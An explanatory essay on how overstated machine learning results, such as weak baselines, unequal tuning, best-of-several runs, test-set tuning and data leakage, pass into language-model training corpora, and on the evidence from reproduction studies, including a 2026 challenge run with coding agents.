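# Overclaimed machine learning papers as training data for AI research models

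## What an overclaimed result is and how it reaches a model

Large language models learn by predicting text, and much of what they can state about machine learning comes from research papers. The typical machine learning paper reports that a new method beats an older one. Some of these reports are wrong, and others overstate what the experiments showed, so a model trained on them may recommend methods that do not work. Such advice matters more in research than it does to a curious reader, and *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier laboratories that already use language models to mine the literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments.

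In an invented paper, researchers propose a new optimizer, the rule for changing a network's weights during training. They compare it with the usual optimizer, their baseline, and report 78.4% accuracy on an image benchmark against the baseline's 76.4%. They tried forty settings of the new optimizer but ran the baseline once, at its default setting. With forty tries, the baseline would have reached 78.3%. Both published numbers are real, but nearly all of the two-point gain comes from the extra tuning.

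The authors write in their abstract that the new optimizer consistently outperforms existing ones, and they post the paper to arXiv, the public server where machine learning researchers share their papers. A company includes arXiv in its training corpus, the text its language model learns from. A year later, an engineer asks the model which optimizer to use, and it recommends the new one, mentioning the two-point improvement. That recommendation relies on a comparison with a baseline that nobody ran properly, even though nobody lied.

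### Four faults that look alike

The invented result's main claim, that the new optimizer beats the old one, is false. Under a fair comparison, the new optimizer wins by only a tenth of a point, which is negligible. A reproduction (an attempt to obtain a paper's result again, with the authors' code or with new code) may not expose this. Rerunning the authors' scripts gives the same two-point gain because the scripts tune the two optimizers unequally.

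The opposite case is a true result that nobody can reproduce because the authors released no code. Suppose a different optimizer really does gain two points, but only with a warm-up schedule that its inventors forgot to describe. Outsiders who try it and fail may well conclude that the claim was false, even though a model that learned it from the paper would be right. A raw count of failed reproductions is therefore hard to interpret.

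A result can also be true but described too strongly. For example, an abstract may present an optimizer that helps small image networks as an optimizer for deep learning. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies such claims, which it describes as "rarely outright false" but stronger than the evidence in the same paper. In the study, a panel of eight language models extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences. The models scored each claim against the body of its paper, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Two human raters checked 30 of the scored claims, with an agreement of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is decent agreement but on a small sample. The method would probably not flag the invented paper's headline number, because the two-point claim matches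 the paper's own table. Peer reviewers might have complained about the baseline, but showing the models the reviews in the study raised the average score by only 0.028.

Fabrication means that the numbers came from no experiment. Intent sets it apart, and the claim can still be true, since someone can make up figures for a method that happens to work.

An *overclaimed result* is a published claim stronger than its evidence supports. The problem can lie in the experiment, such as an untuned baseline, or in the wording, such as an inflated abstract. Fabricated results also count because they have no evidence behind them, but missing code alone doesn't make a result overclaimed. Incentives and experimental habits lead researchers to produce overclaimed results readily. How a model takes them in depends on how its makers train it.

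### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more probable. If the text runs "our optimizer outperforms the baseline by" and continues "two points", the model becomes more likely to produce "two points" in similar contexts. The penalty is the same whether or not the gain was real.

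Post-training comes after pretraining and shapes how the model answers and acts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data in full. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen mainly to strengthen maths, code and question answering, and on another 50 or 100 billion to accustom them to long documents. In post-training, the reasoning version first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

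A program can check a sum or a piece of code in moments, but checking whether an optimizer beats a well-tuned baseline requires training a batch of networks. The reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 covered maths, code, instruction following and general chat, not claims about which training method works best. This last step therefore offered little opportunity to correct whatever the model had absorbed about optimizers during pretraining.

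Bao and colleagues asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from scientists' preprints. Human authors hypothesized the absence of an expected effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. Models without post-training were not consistently better, which suggests that post-training for agreeableness is not the whole cause. Bao and colleagues give publication bias as one possible explanation. Scientists seldom publish null results (findings that an expected effect or improvement is absent), so few appear in the training corpus. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the corpus. Their preprints also came from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, not computing.

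### How papers enter an open corpus

Bao and colleagues left arXiv out of their study partly because its full text is a standard component of pretraining corpora, so models might have reproduced the papers' hypotheses from memory. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), for example, assembled *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens of English text. Some 38.8 million academic papers supplied 70 billion of those tokens, a little over 2%. The team took the papers unchanged from peS2o, an existing collection already cleaned for language modelling.

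That collection descends from an older one, the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus. *S2ORC* (2019) describes a filter that removes PDFs unlikely to be academic papers, such as slides, reports and dissertations. About 30.5 million of 31.3 million files passed. The filter checks whether a document is a paper, so it gives no reason to exclude the invented paper.

Later versions added a second route. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists both peS2o and a separate set of arXiv papers from RedPajama in the training corpus for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues kept the arXiv set for Olmo 3, mainly because it preserves the original LaTeX notation, which helps a model learn to format mathematics. The set covers papers up to April 2023 and holds 21.4 billion tokens. It contributes 50.8 billion tokens to the final mix, so the average passage appears more than twice. They replaced peS2o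 with PDFs crawled from academic sites and paper repositories up to December 2024. These PDFs make up 13.6% of the mix, compared with 0.86% for the arXiv set. The same paper can therefore enter the training data as both LaTeX and a PDF, and its headline number can also enter through web pages that repeat it.

Soldaini and colleagues have some evidence that papers can matter even when they make up under 1% of the training data. They trained small models on different mixtures and measured how well each model predicted academic text. A model trained on 4.9% papers did nearly as well as one trained on 24.2%. This suggests that a modest share of papers is enough for a model to learn what papers are generally like, but it doesn't show whether a model retains a particular claim.

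### What the filters test

The crawl for Olmo 3 started with 238 million PDFs, and 108 million remained after filtering. Ettinger and colleagues removed non-English documents, documents in which spam keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words, near-duplicates, and files containing sensitive personal information. They also removed any document that was more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. If anything, those last two rules are more likely to remove a document full of results than one full of claims.

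They scored web pages for quality with a classifier trained to recognise text resembling chat transcripts, instruction data and answers from Reddit's "explain like I'm five" forum. They discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeated the best up to seven times in the training data. A clear, friendly blog post about the invented optimizer would score well.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes another open project's pipeline, which downloads arXiv's LaTeX files, converts them, removes figures and reference lists, and filters by line length, letter content and encoding errors. If the invented paper had a plot showing how much its results varied between runs, the pipeline would remove the plot and keep the sentence about consistent gains. The project also collects abstracts as separate training text, and authors make their boldest claims in abstracts. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) describes a filter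 on a scientific corpus that removes documents without educational value, such as advertisements.

None of these filters tests whether a text is true. Soldaini and colleagues note that "quality filter" is a poor description of what such filters do. They settled open questions about curation by training small models on each version of the data and keeping the version whose model scored best on a set of benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense, reading and general science. That is a sensible way to build a general-purpose model, but it can't detect a false belief about optimizers, because such a belief doesn't lower a model's score on a commonsense test.

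The nearest thing to a truth filter comes from ByteDance. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, had a language model grade arXiv papers from 1 to 10 on scientific rigour, support for the claims, novelty, clarity and the like. They discarded everything below 8, which left about 356,000 papers. This is a real attempt to judge substance, but it has three weaknesses where overclaiming is concerned:

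- The strict cut applied only to the set for fine-tuning, a form of post-training. For the much larger pretraining-style corpus, a small model removed only clearly defective papers, and 1.8 million remained.
- The grader judged the text and reran nothing. The pipeline also cuts out appendices, which is where authors tend to record how many settings they tried.
- The filters remove errata from all the training data. If the inventors of the optimizer later published a correction, the correction would go and the paper would stay.

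Xu and colleagues then had a model write a plan and a running deliberation around each paper, in the first person, as if by the author. This roughly doubled the text, from 30 billion tokens to between 57 and 60 billion. They told the model that every number and claim it added must be recoverable from the paper. This guards against new errors, but it also means that the model repeats an overclaimed gain and adds reasoning that leads up to it.

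Commercial laboratories may screen their training data more strictly than open projects do, but Soldaini and colleagues found that the makers of leading proprietary models disclosed little or nothing about their data. The open projects are therefore the best available guide to common practice. A corpus builder could in principle remove doubtful papers, give them less weight or label them, but someone would first have to identify those papers.

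### Scoring what a model knows

A model trained on overclaimed papers might still judge methods well, because its training data also includes failed reproductions, sceptical reviews and many papers that contradict each other. Researchers can check this by asking the model for probabilities and comparing them with the results of fair tests.

Suppose ten papers each report that a new optimizer works, and four of those claims would hold under a fair, independent test. The *reported success rate*, the share of papers on a kind of method that report it works, is 100%. The *survival rate*, the share of those claims that would hold under such a test, is 40%. A reader of the papers mostly sees the reported success rate and would need experiments to learn the survival rate.

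*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities assigned to claims and how often those claims prove true. If a forecaster is well calibrated, four in ten of the claims they rate at 0.4 should be true. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank true claims above false ones, whatever probabilities are stated. A common measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

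The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, responds to both. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a claim that holds and 0 for one that fails. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.9 about a true claim pays (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who says 0.9 about a false claim pays (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A model that takes the ten papers nearly at their word and answers 0.9 every time pays 0.01 four times and 0.81 six times, which averages 0.49. Here is how it compares with three other forecasters on the same ten claims:

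| Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | No | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 for all ten | Yes | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 for the four true claims, 0.85 for the six false ones | No | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 for five claims (three true), 0.2 for the other five (one true) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.20 |

A forecaster that gives 0.95 when the answer is yes and 0.85 when it is no has a poor score, but it ranks the cases perfectly, and anyone who checked a few of its answers could learn to read 0.85 as "no". A forecaster that gives 0.4 every time has a much better score but can't help anybody choose an optimizer.

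The squared gap also gives the best expected score to an honest forecaster, which matters for training as well as testing. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. If a claim has a true chance *q* of holding and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The plain gap, without the square, lacks this property. When *q* is 0.4, an honest answer of 0.4 has an expected gap of 0.48, while an answer of 0 has an expected gap of 0.40, so the rule would reward a forecaster for claiming certainty it does not have.

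To identify which methods work, a model trained on this literature would have to beat 0.24 in the example, the score anyone could get from the survival rate alone. To do that, it needs some way to distinguish the four sound papers from the other six, even though all ten report success.

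## How machine learning papers overstate their results

When papers all report success, a reader can identify the sound ones only by knowing how the others go wrong. Researchers who re-run published experiments keep finding the same few causes of overstated results, most of which involve no dishonesty. A careful reader could spot some of them in a paper's text, but others leave no trace there, which is a problem for a language model that learns from the text alone.

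### Weak and stale baselines

A new method looks better when its authors compare it with a poor version of the old one. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured how often this happens in research that uses neural networks to solve fluid flow equations faster than conventional software. They found 82 papers that compared speeds. The authors claimed that machine learning was faster in 76 of them and reported that it was slower in only four.

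McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 claimed wins against two rules. The first is that a speed comparison must be made at equal accuracy or equal running time. A conventional solver runs much faster but less accurately on a coarser grid, so timing it at full precision against a rough neural network proves little. They point out that this method could make a solver appear orders of magnitude faster than itself. The second rule is that the conventional solver must be efficient for the equation being solved. Sixty of the papers (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 passed both, and two were doubtful.

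Those verdicts are judgment calls, and specialists could disagree about which solver counts as efficient. The reruns are harder to dispute. McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines, and the conventional solver beat the neural network in seven. A claimed 24-fold speedup became a tenfold slowdown, and a claimed 12-fold speedup became a slowdown of between 35 and 500 times. In the most cited paper in the review, the neural network still won, but by a factor of seven instead of a thousand. McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field.

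Graph machine learning, which makes predictions about networks such as molecules or citation links, has a problem with stale baselines. Papers report a score for an old method that is lower than one already published for it. As of October 2026, *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) had used language models to extract 27,723 results from the tables of 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a score significantly below a value that another paper had already recorded for it.

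That figure sounds worse than it is, because a paper contains many results and only 16.8% of individual results had a better earlier value. If each result independently had that chance, a paper with just six results would have a 67% chance of containing at least one with a better earlier value. Ritzert also didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, and some of the better earlier values are probably lucky runs.

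The biggest caveat is that two scores under the same name may come from incompatible protocols, such as different evaluation procedures or metrics. Ritzert's software screens out the obvious mismatches, but he concedes that judging compatibility is hard even for people. He also matched methods by name, so a standard network with a few extra components may count as the plain version. The software would also err in the opposite direction by missing some better earlier values. On ten papers that he checked by hand, it was almost always right about the results it extracted but found only 63.9% of them.

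Even so, many of the gaps are large. In 38.5% of the stale cases, the better value closed at least half the distance between the baseline and the best score on record. On one dataset of molecules, a simple network from the standard family held the record, although the paper that introduced the dataset had reported a much weaker score for it. That weaker score made newer architectures look like a bigger advance than they were. Authors also leave out baselines that would make their methods look weaker. Among papers reporting results on Cornell, a small dataset, 57.3% contained no graph method that beat the best known score of a plain network that ignores the graph.

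### Unequal tuning

The inventors of the imaginary optimizer tried forty settings for their own method and one for the baseline. Real optimizer papers have a similar problem. Most compare a new optimizer with AdamW, the usual choice for training language models. *Navigating LLM Valley*, a 2026 survey of the area, lists nine groups of settings that need tuning before AdamW counts as a strong baseline, including the learning rate (the size of each step), the length of the warm-up, and the batch size (how much data the model processes per step). The survey also recommends comparable tuning budgets for both optimizers.

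In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on comparable budgets and used them to train language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In the first phase, they started each optimizer near its inventors' settings, then varied one setting at a time and kept any change that clearly reduced the model's prediction error, repeating this until no change helped. For the larger models, they retuned only the settings that had proved sensitive to scale, or predicted the best values from the smaller runs.

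To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve showing how AdamW's error falls as it trains on more text. They then read off how much text AdamW would need to match the rival. If the rival reaches some error after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3. No optimizer exceeded about 1.4, and several had come with much larger claims:

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Re-measured by Wen and colleagues |
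|---|---|---|
| Soap | 1.4× | 1.3–1.4× on the smallest models, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Muon | 2× | 1.3–1.4× on the smallest models, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| MARS | 2× | Under 1.2×, the average for optimizers of its type |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2×, the average for optimizers of its type |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant speedup below 0.5 billion parameters |

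Wen and colleagues list ten claims that a new optimizer is faster than AdamW, and eight of them report a speedup of exactly two. This is likely because many of the papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe makes AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, so a new optimizer could show a twofold speedup over that baseline without improving on a well-tuned AdamW. Soap's inventors tuned their baseline separately, and their claim came closest to the re-measured value.

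Sophia's inventors followed the right procedure by tuning AdamW's learning rate, but they still ended up with a weak baseline because their code did not fully shuffle the training data. Under those conditions, AdamW works best with a much lower learning rate than it otherwise would.

The way researchers measure a speedup can also inflate it. Training runs usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and the error drops quickly during this phase. Many authors stop timing when the new optimizer reaches a target error. *ARO* (2026) explains that the new optimizer then enters and finishes this final phase earlier than AdamW, which exaggerates its lead, though the ranking may still be correct. Comparing two runs partway through is even riskier, because Wen and colleagues found that the error curves can cross several times before the end.

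Unequal tuning can hurt new methods as well. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, tested optimizers designed to work without a hand-picked learning rate. These did poorly across eight varied tasks with the default settings from the literature. A search for better defaults improved them a lot, but the best still did slightly worse than a standard optimizer tuned the same way. A model that learned the published defaults would pass on bad settings even where the method was decent.

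Later work confirms that some of the gains are real. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again finds a speedup of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, and introduces a modified version with a speedup of 20–30%. The modified version also outperformed AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but both runs in that test used hand-picked settings, the practice Wen and colleagues blame for weak baselines.

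*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares optimizers on four tasks, with every optimizer tuned equally carefully. Nothing beat AdamW on two of the tasks, the margins were tiny on a third, and Muon and a variant of MARS won clearly only on the fourth. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reviews other recent benchmarks, and Muon and related methods came out ahead in several of them. A model that learned from the original papers that Muon beats AdamW would be right in many settings, but it would be badly wrong if it also learned that Muon is twice as fast.

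Careful tests can also disagree. Wen and colleagues rank Muon above MARS, while a benchmark from the same period by Semenov and colleagues ranks MARS above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size, since the other team did its most thorough tuning with much smaller batches. The better optimizer may therefore depend on batch size, and so on how many chips a team can use.

### Choosing the best of several runs

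Training a network involves chance because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, and both depend on a number called the seed. Suppose two methods are equally good and each one's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Researchers run the new method ten times and report its best run, but they run the baseline once.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a single run has about a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or 0.50, so the best of the ten exceeds that level half the time. On average, the best run scores slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations, because an occasional very lucky run pulls the mean up. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that is an apparent gain of about 0.77 points from a method with no advantage.

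The new method will also beat the baseline ten times out of eleven, because all eleven runs are equally likely to come top and ten of them belong to the new method. The average spurious gain grows with the number of runs, from 0.28 points for the best of two to 1.08 for the best of forty. About half of the imaginary optimizer's two-point gain could therefore have come from picking the best of forty settings, even if all forty were equally good.

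Whether this matters depends on how much the scores vary. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined models trained to solve mathematics problems. One popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 questions from a mathematics competition, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points. When they changed only the seed used to generate answers, scores on the small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten runs would beat the average by 7.7 points.

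They then re-tested several published models under uniform conditions, averaging ten runs on the smaller tests and three on the larger ones. The developers of three models called Open-RS had used reinforcement learning to improve a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported gains of 10–15% on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. Here are the re-measured scores, together with those for DeepScaleR, which other developers built from the same starting model:

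| Test | Starting model | Open-RS1 | Open-RS2 | Open-RS3 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 28.7 | 28.9 | 31.3 | 29.7 | 37.0 |
| AIME'25 | 22.3 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 24.7 | 30.3 |
| AMC'23 | 71.5 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 76.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.4 | 53.2 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 55.5 |

None of the Open-RS models improved significantly on the starting model, while DeepScaleR clearly did. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the Open-RS developers as averaging over 32 sets of answers, so it would be unfair to conclude that they picked a lucky run. Scores can also change for other reasons. The same model's score moved by up to 8 points between computing clusters, and by up to 15 points with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

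Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains in models that had not already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The re-test therefore undermines particular claims, not reinforcement learning as a whole.

Reporting the spread between runs lets readers judge a gain for themselves. Ritzert found that the share of graph learning papers reporting standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022, and has stayed there since. But a standard deviation describes only the runs that the authors kept.

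### Tuning on the test set

Researchers normally train a network on one part of their data, choose its settings using a second part (the validation set), and save a third (the test set) for the final score. Textbooks treat choosing the settings by their test scores as a serious mistake, because the winning setting's score is then partly due to luck on those particular examples.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that tuning on the test set is common, including in the published code for several famous image and language models. They measured how much it inflates test scores, using five benchmarks and eight network designs on each. In every round they split the data again, trained a design with 30 random hyperparameter settings, and picked one winner by validation score and another by test score. The inflation is the difference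 between the two winners' test scores. They ran 30 rounds for each design on each benchmark, training 36,000 models in total.

The inflation was small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it averaged between 0.08 and 0.18 points depending on the design. The worst case was 2.81 points, on a language test with few examples. In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between rounds.

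Tuning on the test set distorts a comparison more when only some of the designs are tuned that way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all the designs on the test set, only 2 of the 40 changed rank, and the best design stayed the best on every benchmark. When they tuned one design on the test set but not its rivals, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 cases. Authors promoting a new method have a reason to create this imbalance. The comparison with random noise slightly understates the problem, because noise averages out over many papers while this bias always inflates the result.

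The experiment also tried settings at random, and researchers who study each result before choosing the next setting could inflate their results more. Still, an inflation of a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10 is trivial compared with the error from a baseline that runs at half its proper speed. A corpus builder who could detect only one of these faults would do better to look for bad baselines.

### Data leakage

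Leakage happens when information about the test examples gets into training. For example, a researcher might want to diagnose a disease from brain scans, with 10,000 measurements for each of 100 people. She first picks the 20 measurements that best separate patients from healthy people across all 100, and only then sets some people aside for testing. With so many measurements, some will separate patients from healthy people by chance, and she has picked ones that also do so in the test group. Her model can then score better than chance on the test group even if the scans contain no useful information.

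The best-known count of such errors comes from *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), which gathered 20 surveys from 17 fields that together found errors in 329 papers. McGreivy and Hakim cite a later version of the count, with 22 surveys and 294 papers. Neither total gives an error rate, because some of the surveys examined dozens of papers and others reported on a single faulty one. Kapoor and Narayanan also included only science that uses machine learning to make predictions, not research on new methods. Their count therefore shows that leakage is widespread in fields such as medicine, but not how often it affects papers on new methods, such as optimizers.

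Kapoor and Narayanan's case study was civil war prediction, where researchers believed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They found a leakage error in every paper that claimed this. With the errors fixed, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan add that nobody could have caught any of these errors by reading the papers.

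### Unreported failures

Authors also choose which results to mention. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled papers on machine learning for equations of this kind and looked at the 232 whose abstracts described results as positive or negative. Of those abstracts, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both kinds, and none gave only negative ones.

To check whether that imbalance simply means that the methods work, McGreivy and Hakim compared two groups of papers on fluid equations: the 76 that claimed a speed advantage, and a random sample of 60 on a popular technique that specialists know to be slower than conventional solvers. If favorable and unfavorable results were equally likely to be reported, both groups should discuss speed about equally often. But 80% of the first group compared speeds in the abstract, while 8% of the second did. Only 12% of the second group made the comparison anywhere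 in the paper.

Some authors in the second group may have cared about something other than speed, and McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of biased reporting, not proof. But the gap is very large, and a training corpus would contain information about speed from the papers where machine learning wins but very little from the papers where it loses.

Unpublished failures can still leave a visible pattern in what does get published. In published studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders, reported accuracy tends to fall as the number of patients grows, even though more data should make a model more accurate, or at least no worse. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024) argue in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* that overfitting and selective publication cause this. Overfitting here means fitting a model to the quirks of its own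 test data, which leakage and repeated testing both allow.

Selective publication can make a method look more accurate than it is. Suppose a method is right 75% of the time and researchers publish only when they measure more than 80%. With 25 test patients, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of nearly 9 percentage points, so roughly a quarter of studies exceed 80% by luck. With 400 patients, the standard deviation is about 2 points, and only around one study in a hundred does. The published literature then fills up with small studies that overstate the method's accuracy.

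Saidi and colleagues used this idea to correct published accuracies. They assume that the accuracy measured with *n* patients is *A* + *αn^β* plus noise, where *α* and *β* are negative, so that true accuracy rises towards a ceiling *A* as *n* grows. The noise has a random part and an upward bias from overfitting, both of which shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. They also assume that only results above some unknown threshold are published. They can then estimate the ceiling by fitting this model to the published results.

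The corrected ceiling for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain images was 88%, with a plausible range of 84–96%. A later study with a sample of 85,721 reported 91%, which is within that range. For schizophrenia the corrected ceiling was 73% (70–81%), and a larger study reported 80%, just inside the range. For autism the correction was too small, giving 87% (80–93%) when a larger study reached only 75%. The correction can therefore recover something close to the truth from a biased literature, but it needs many papers on the same question, and three comparisons are too few to show that it is reliable.

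### Wording that outruns the evidence

James and colleagues tested their method, which scores overstatement from 0 to 1, on four versions of a claim about how a language model's internal representations change during training. They changed only the wording and kept the evidence the same. A version saying that the authors "formally prove" the effect scored 0.85, since the evidence was experimental and the paper contained no such proof. A version beginning with "our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

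In the dataset, the more overstated claims contained more words that express certainty about likelihood ("will", "guaranteed") and extent ("fully", "completely"), and slightly fewer words that point to evidence, such as "show" and "demonstrate". Conditions and tentative suggestions appeared in fewer than 5% of all claims. A model that learns to write about research from abstracts will therefore also learn their confident tone.

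Language models can learn to spot this kind of exaggeration. Training a fairly small model on the scored claims raised the correlation between its scores and the reference scores from 0.43 to 0.65. But other language models produced the reference scores, so the result shows only that overstated wording has a recognisable style.

### What a reader of the paper could detect

Exaggerated wording is the easiest fault to catch, because the claim and the evidence are in the same document. A specialist could also catch many of the unfair speed comparisons in fluid research, because authors usually name the conventional solver and its resolution, and anyone who knows the field can see that a coarser grid would have been faster. Any reader can see when standard deviations are missing. Some authors openly describe tuning on their evaluation data. Fregonara and colleagues quote the developers of BERT,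 an influential language model from 2018, as saying they chose the settings that did best on the same data that others use for final scores.

A paper's abstract sometimes overstates a result that the rest of the paper corrects. In three of the fluid papers, the abstract gave the gain over a weak baseline, while the results section or appendix also included a comparison with a stronger one. A careful human reader would find that comparison, but a model's training text might leave it out, since some corpus builders add abstracts as separate documents and the ByteDance pipeline cuts out appendices.

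Stale baselines and unpublished failures are visible only across many papers. Someone reading a graph-learning paper can tell that its baseline score is too low only if they have also read the earlier papers. Pretraining doesn't require a language model to compare the scores that different papers report for the same method, even though a model trained on the whole field has in a sense read all of them. Ritzert had to build special software to make this comparison. A model could perhaps make it too if it were given the papers and asked to.

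The remaining faults may leave no evidence in the text. Unless the authors say so, a reader can't tell whether a result is from a single run or the best of ten, or how many settings were tried by hand. Tuning on the test set may show up only in the code, as it does in some well-known image projects, where the program's messages label the validation data as the "test" set. Sophia's shuffling problem was also in the code, and a reader who checked the paper for a properly tuned baseline would have been satisfied. As the civil war studies show, readers can also miss leakage if they don't examine the data and the analysis.

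The size of the claim is the one remaining clue, and it is indirect. McGreivy and Hakim noticed that papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, and the smallest claim on Wen and colleagues' list was the closest to its re-measured value. A reader who distrusts large gains will be right more often than one who believes everything, but this is only a rule of thumb. With the most cited of the fluid papers, that reader would correctly doubt the thousandfold speedup but might also reject a method that really was seven times faster.

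## How many published results hold up when checked

Several common faults can't be detected from a paper's text, so the only way to learn how many results hold up is to rerun the experiments. For years, people did this by hand. In 2019 the machine learning researcher Edward Raff reported that he had tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code and had succeeded with 162 (64%). Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues cite his count in *RECLAIM* (2026), alongside studies that attribute failed reproductions to missing code, missing data and vague descriptions of experiments.

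Raff deliberately avoided using the authors' code, for reasons he explained in *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient. A paper should convey what its authors learned, and if nobody can get the result without their code, it may not have done that. The code may also contain bugs that improve the results. Someone who reimplements the method won't inherit those bugs, so a successful reimplementation is better evidence than a successful rerun of the authors' scripts. A failed reimplementation is weaker evidence than a failed rerun, because new code brings new bugs and the paper may omit a setting that matters.

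Raff's count is now mainly of historical interest because it predates nearly all research on large language models. In 2026, several teams used coding agents (language models that write and run programs) to check far more papers than one person could.

### Thousands of attempts by coding agents

The largest effort was a public challenge to reproduce papers from ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The organizers were Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing papers. Participants chose papers, set coding agents to work on them, and published a logbook of each attempt. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The results for those papers overlap, so they don't add up to 100%:

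- In 51% of the papers, at least one attempt verified at least one claim.
- In 266 papers (12%), the agents reproduced everything they set out to check.
- In 23%, at least one claim was false or in dispute.
- In 242 papers (11%), independent teams reached conflicting results.

Abid also gives a total of 35,908 claims, which would be 16 per paper. That is about three times as many as the leading participants' logbooks contained, so the total probably counts some claims once for every team that tried them, or includes papers that nobody attempted.

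Many of the tests were small. The invitation, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, which buys little computing for machine learning. The rules from Hugging Face (2026) defined a "toy" test as one that used part of the data, a simplified stand-in for the task, or a model far weaker than the original. One logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, describes a test that the participant labelled toy-scale. An agent gave a model ten maths problems to see whether extra attempts would solve any that the first attempt had missed, and they solved none. But each problem was worth ten percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected a gain of two points.

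If a paper relied on a commercial model that wasn't its main contribution, participants could use a comparable open model instead and still get full credit. The replacement alone didn't make a test toy-scale. It kept costs down, but it could also cause a test to fail.

A language model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook. It awarded two points for each claim that an agent fully reproduced or fully falsified, one point for a toy-scale reproduction, and no points otherwise. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organizers told it not to trust the agents' own conclusions. But it could only assess the evidence it was given, so if two agents tested the same claim in different ways, both could get a favorable verdict for opposite conclusions.

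Participants often reached opposite verdicts on the same claim. In a reply to ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, a commenter who had rebuilt the leaderboard from its records reported 405 claims, spread over 240 papers, that were marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical result about a parameter whose allowed range included 2/3. ProCreations tested exactly 2/3 at 60 widths, and the result failed. Another participant tested four smaller values at three widths, dismissed a miss at 0.66 as slow convergence, and got a verdict of "verified". The first test was clearly better, so the two verdicts don't deserve equal weight.

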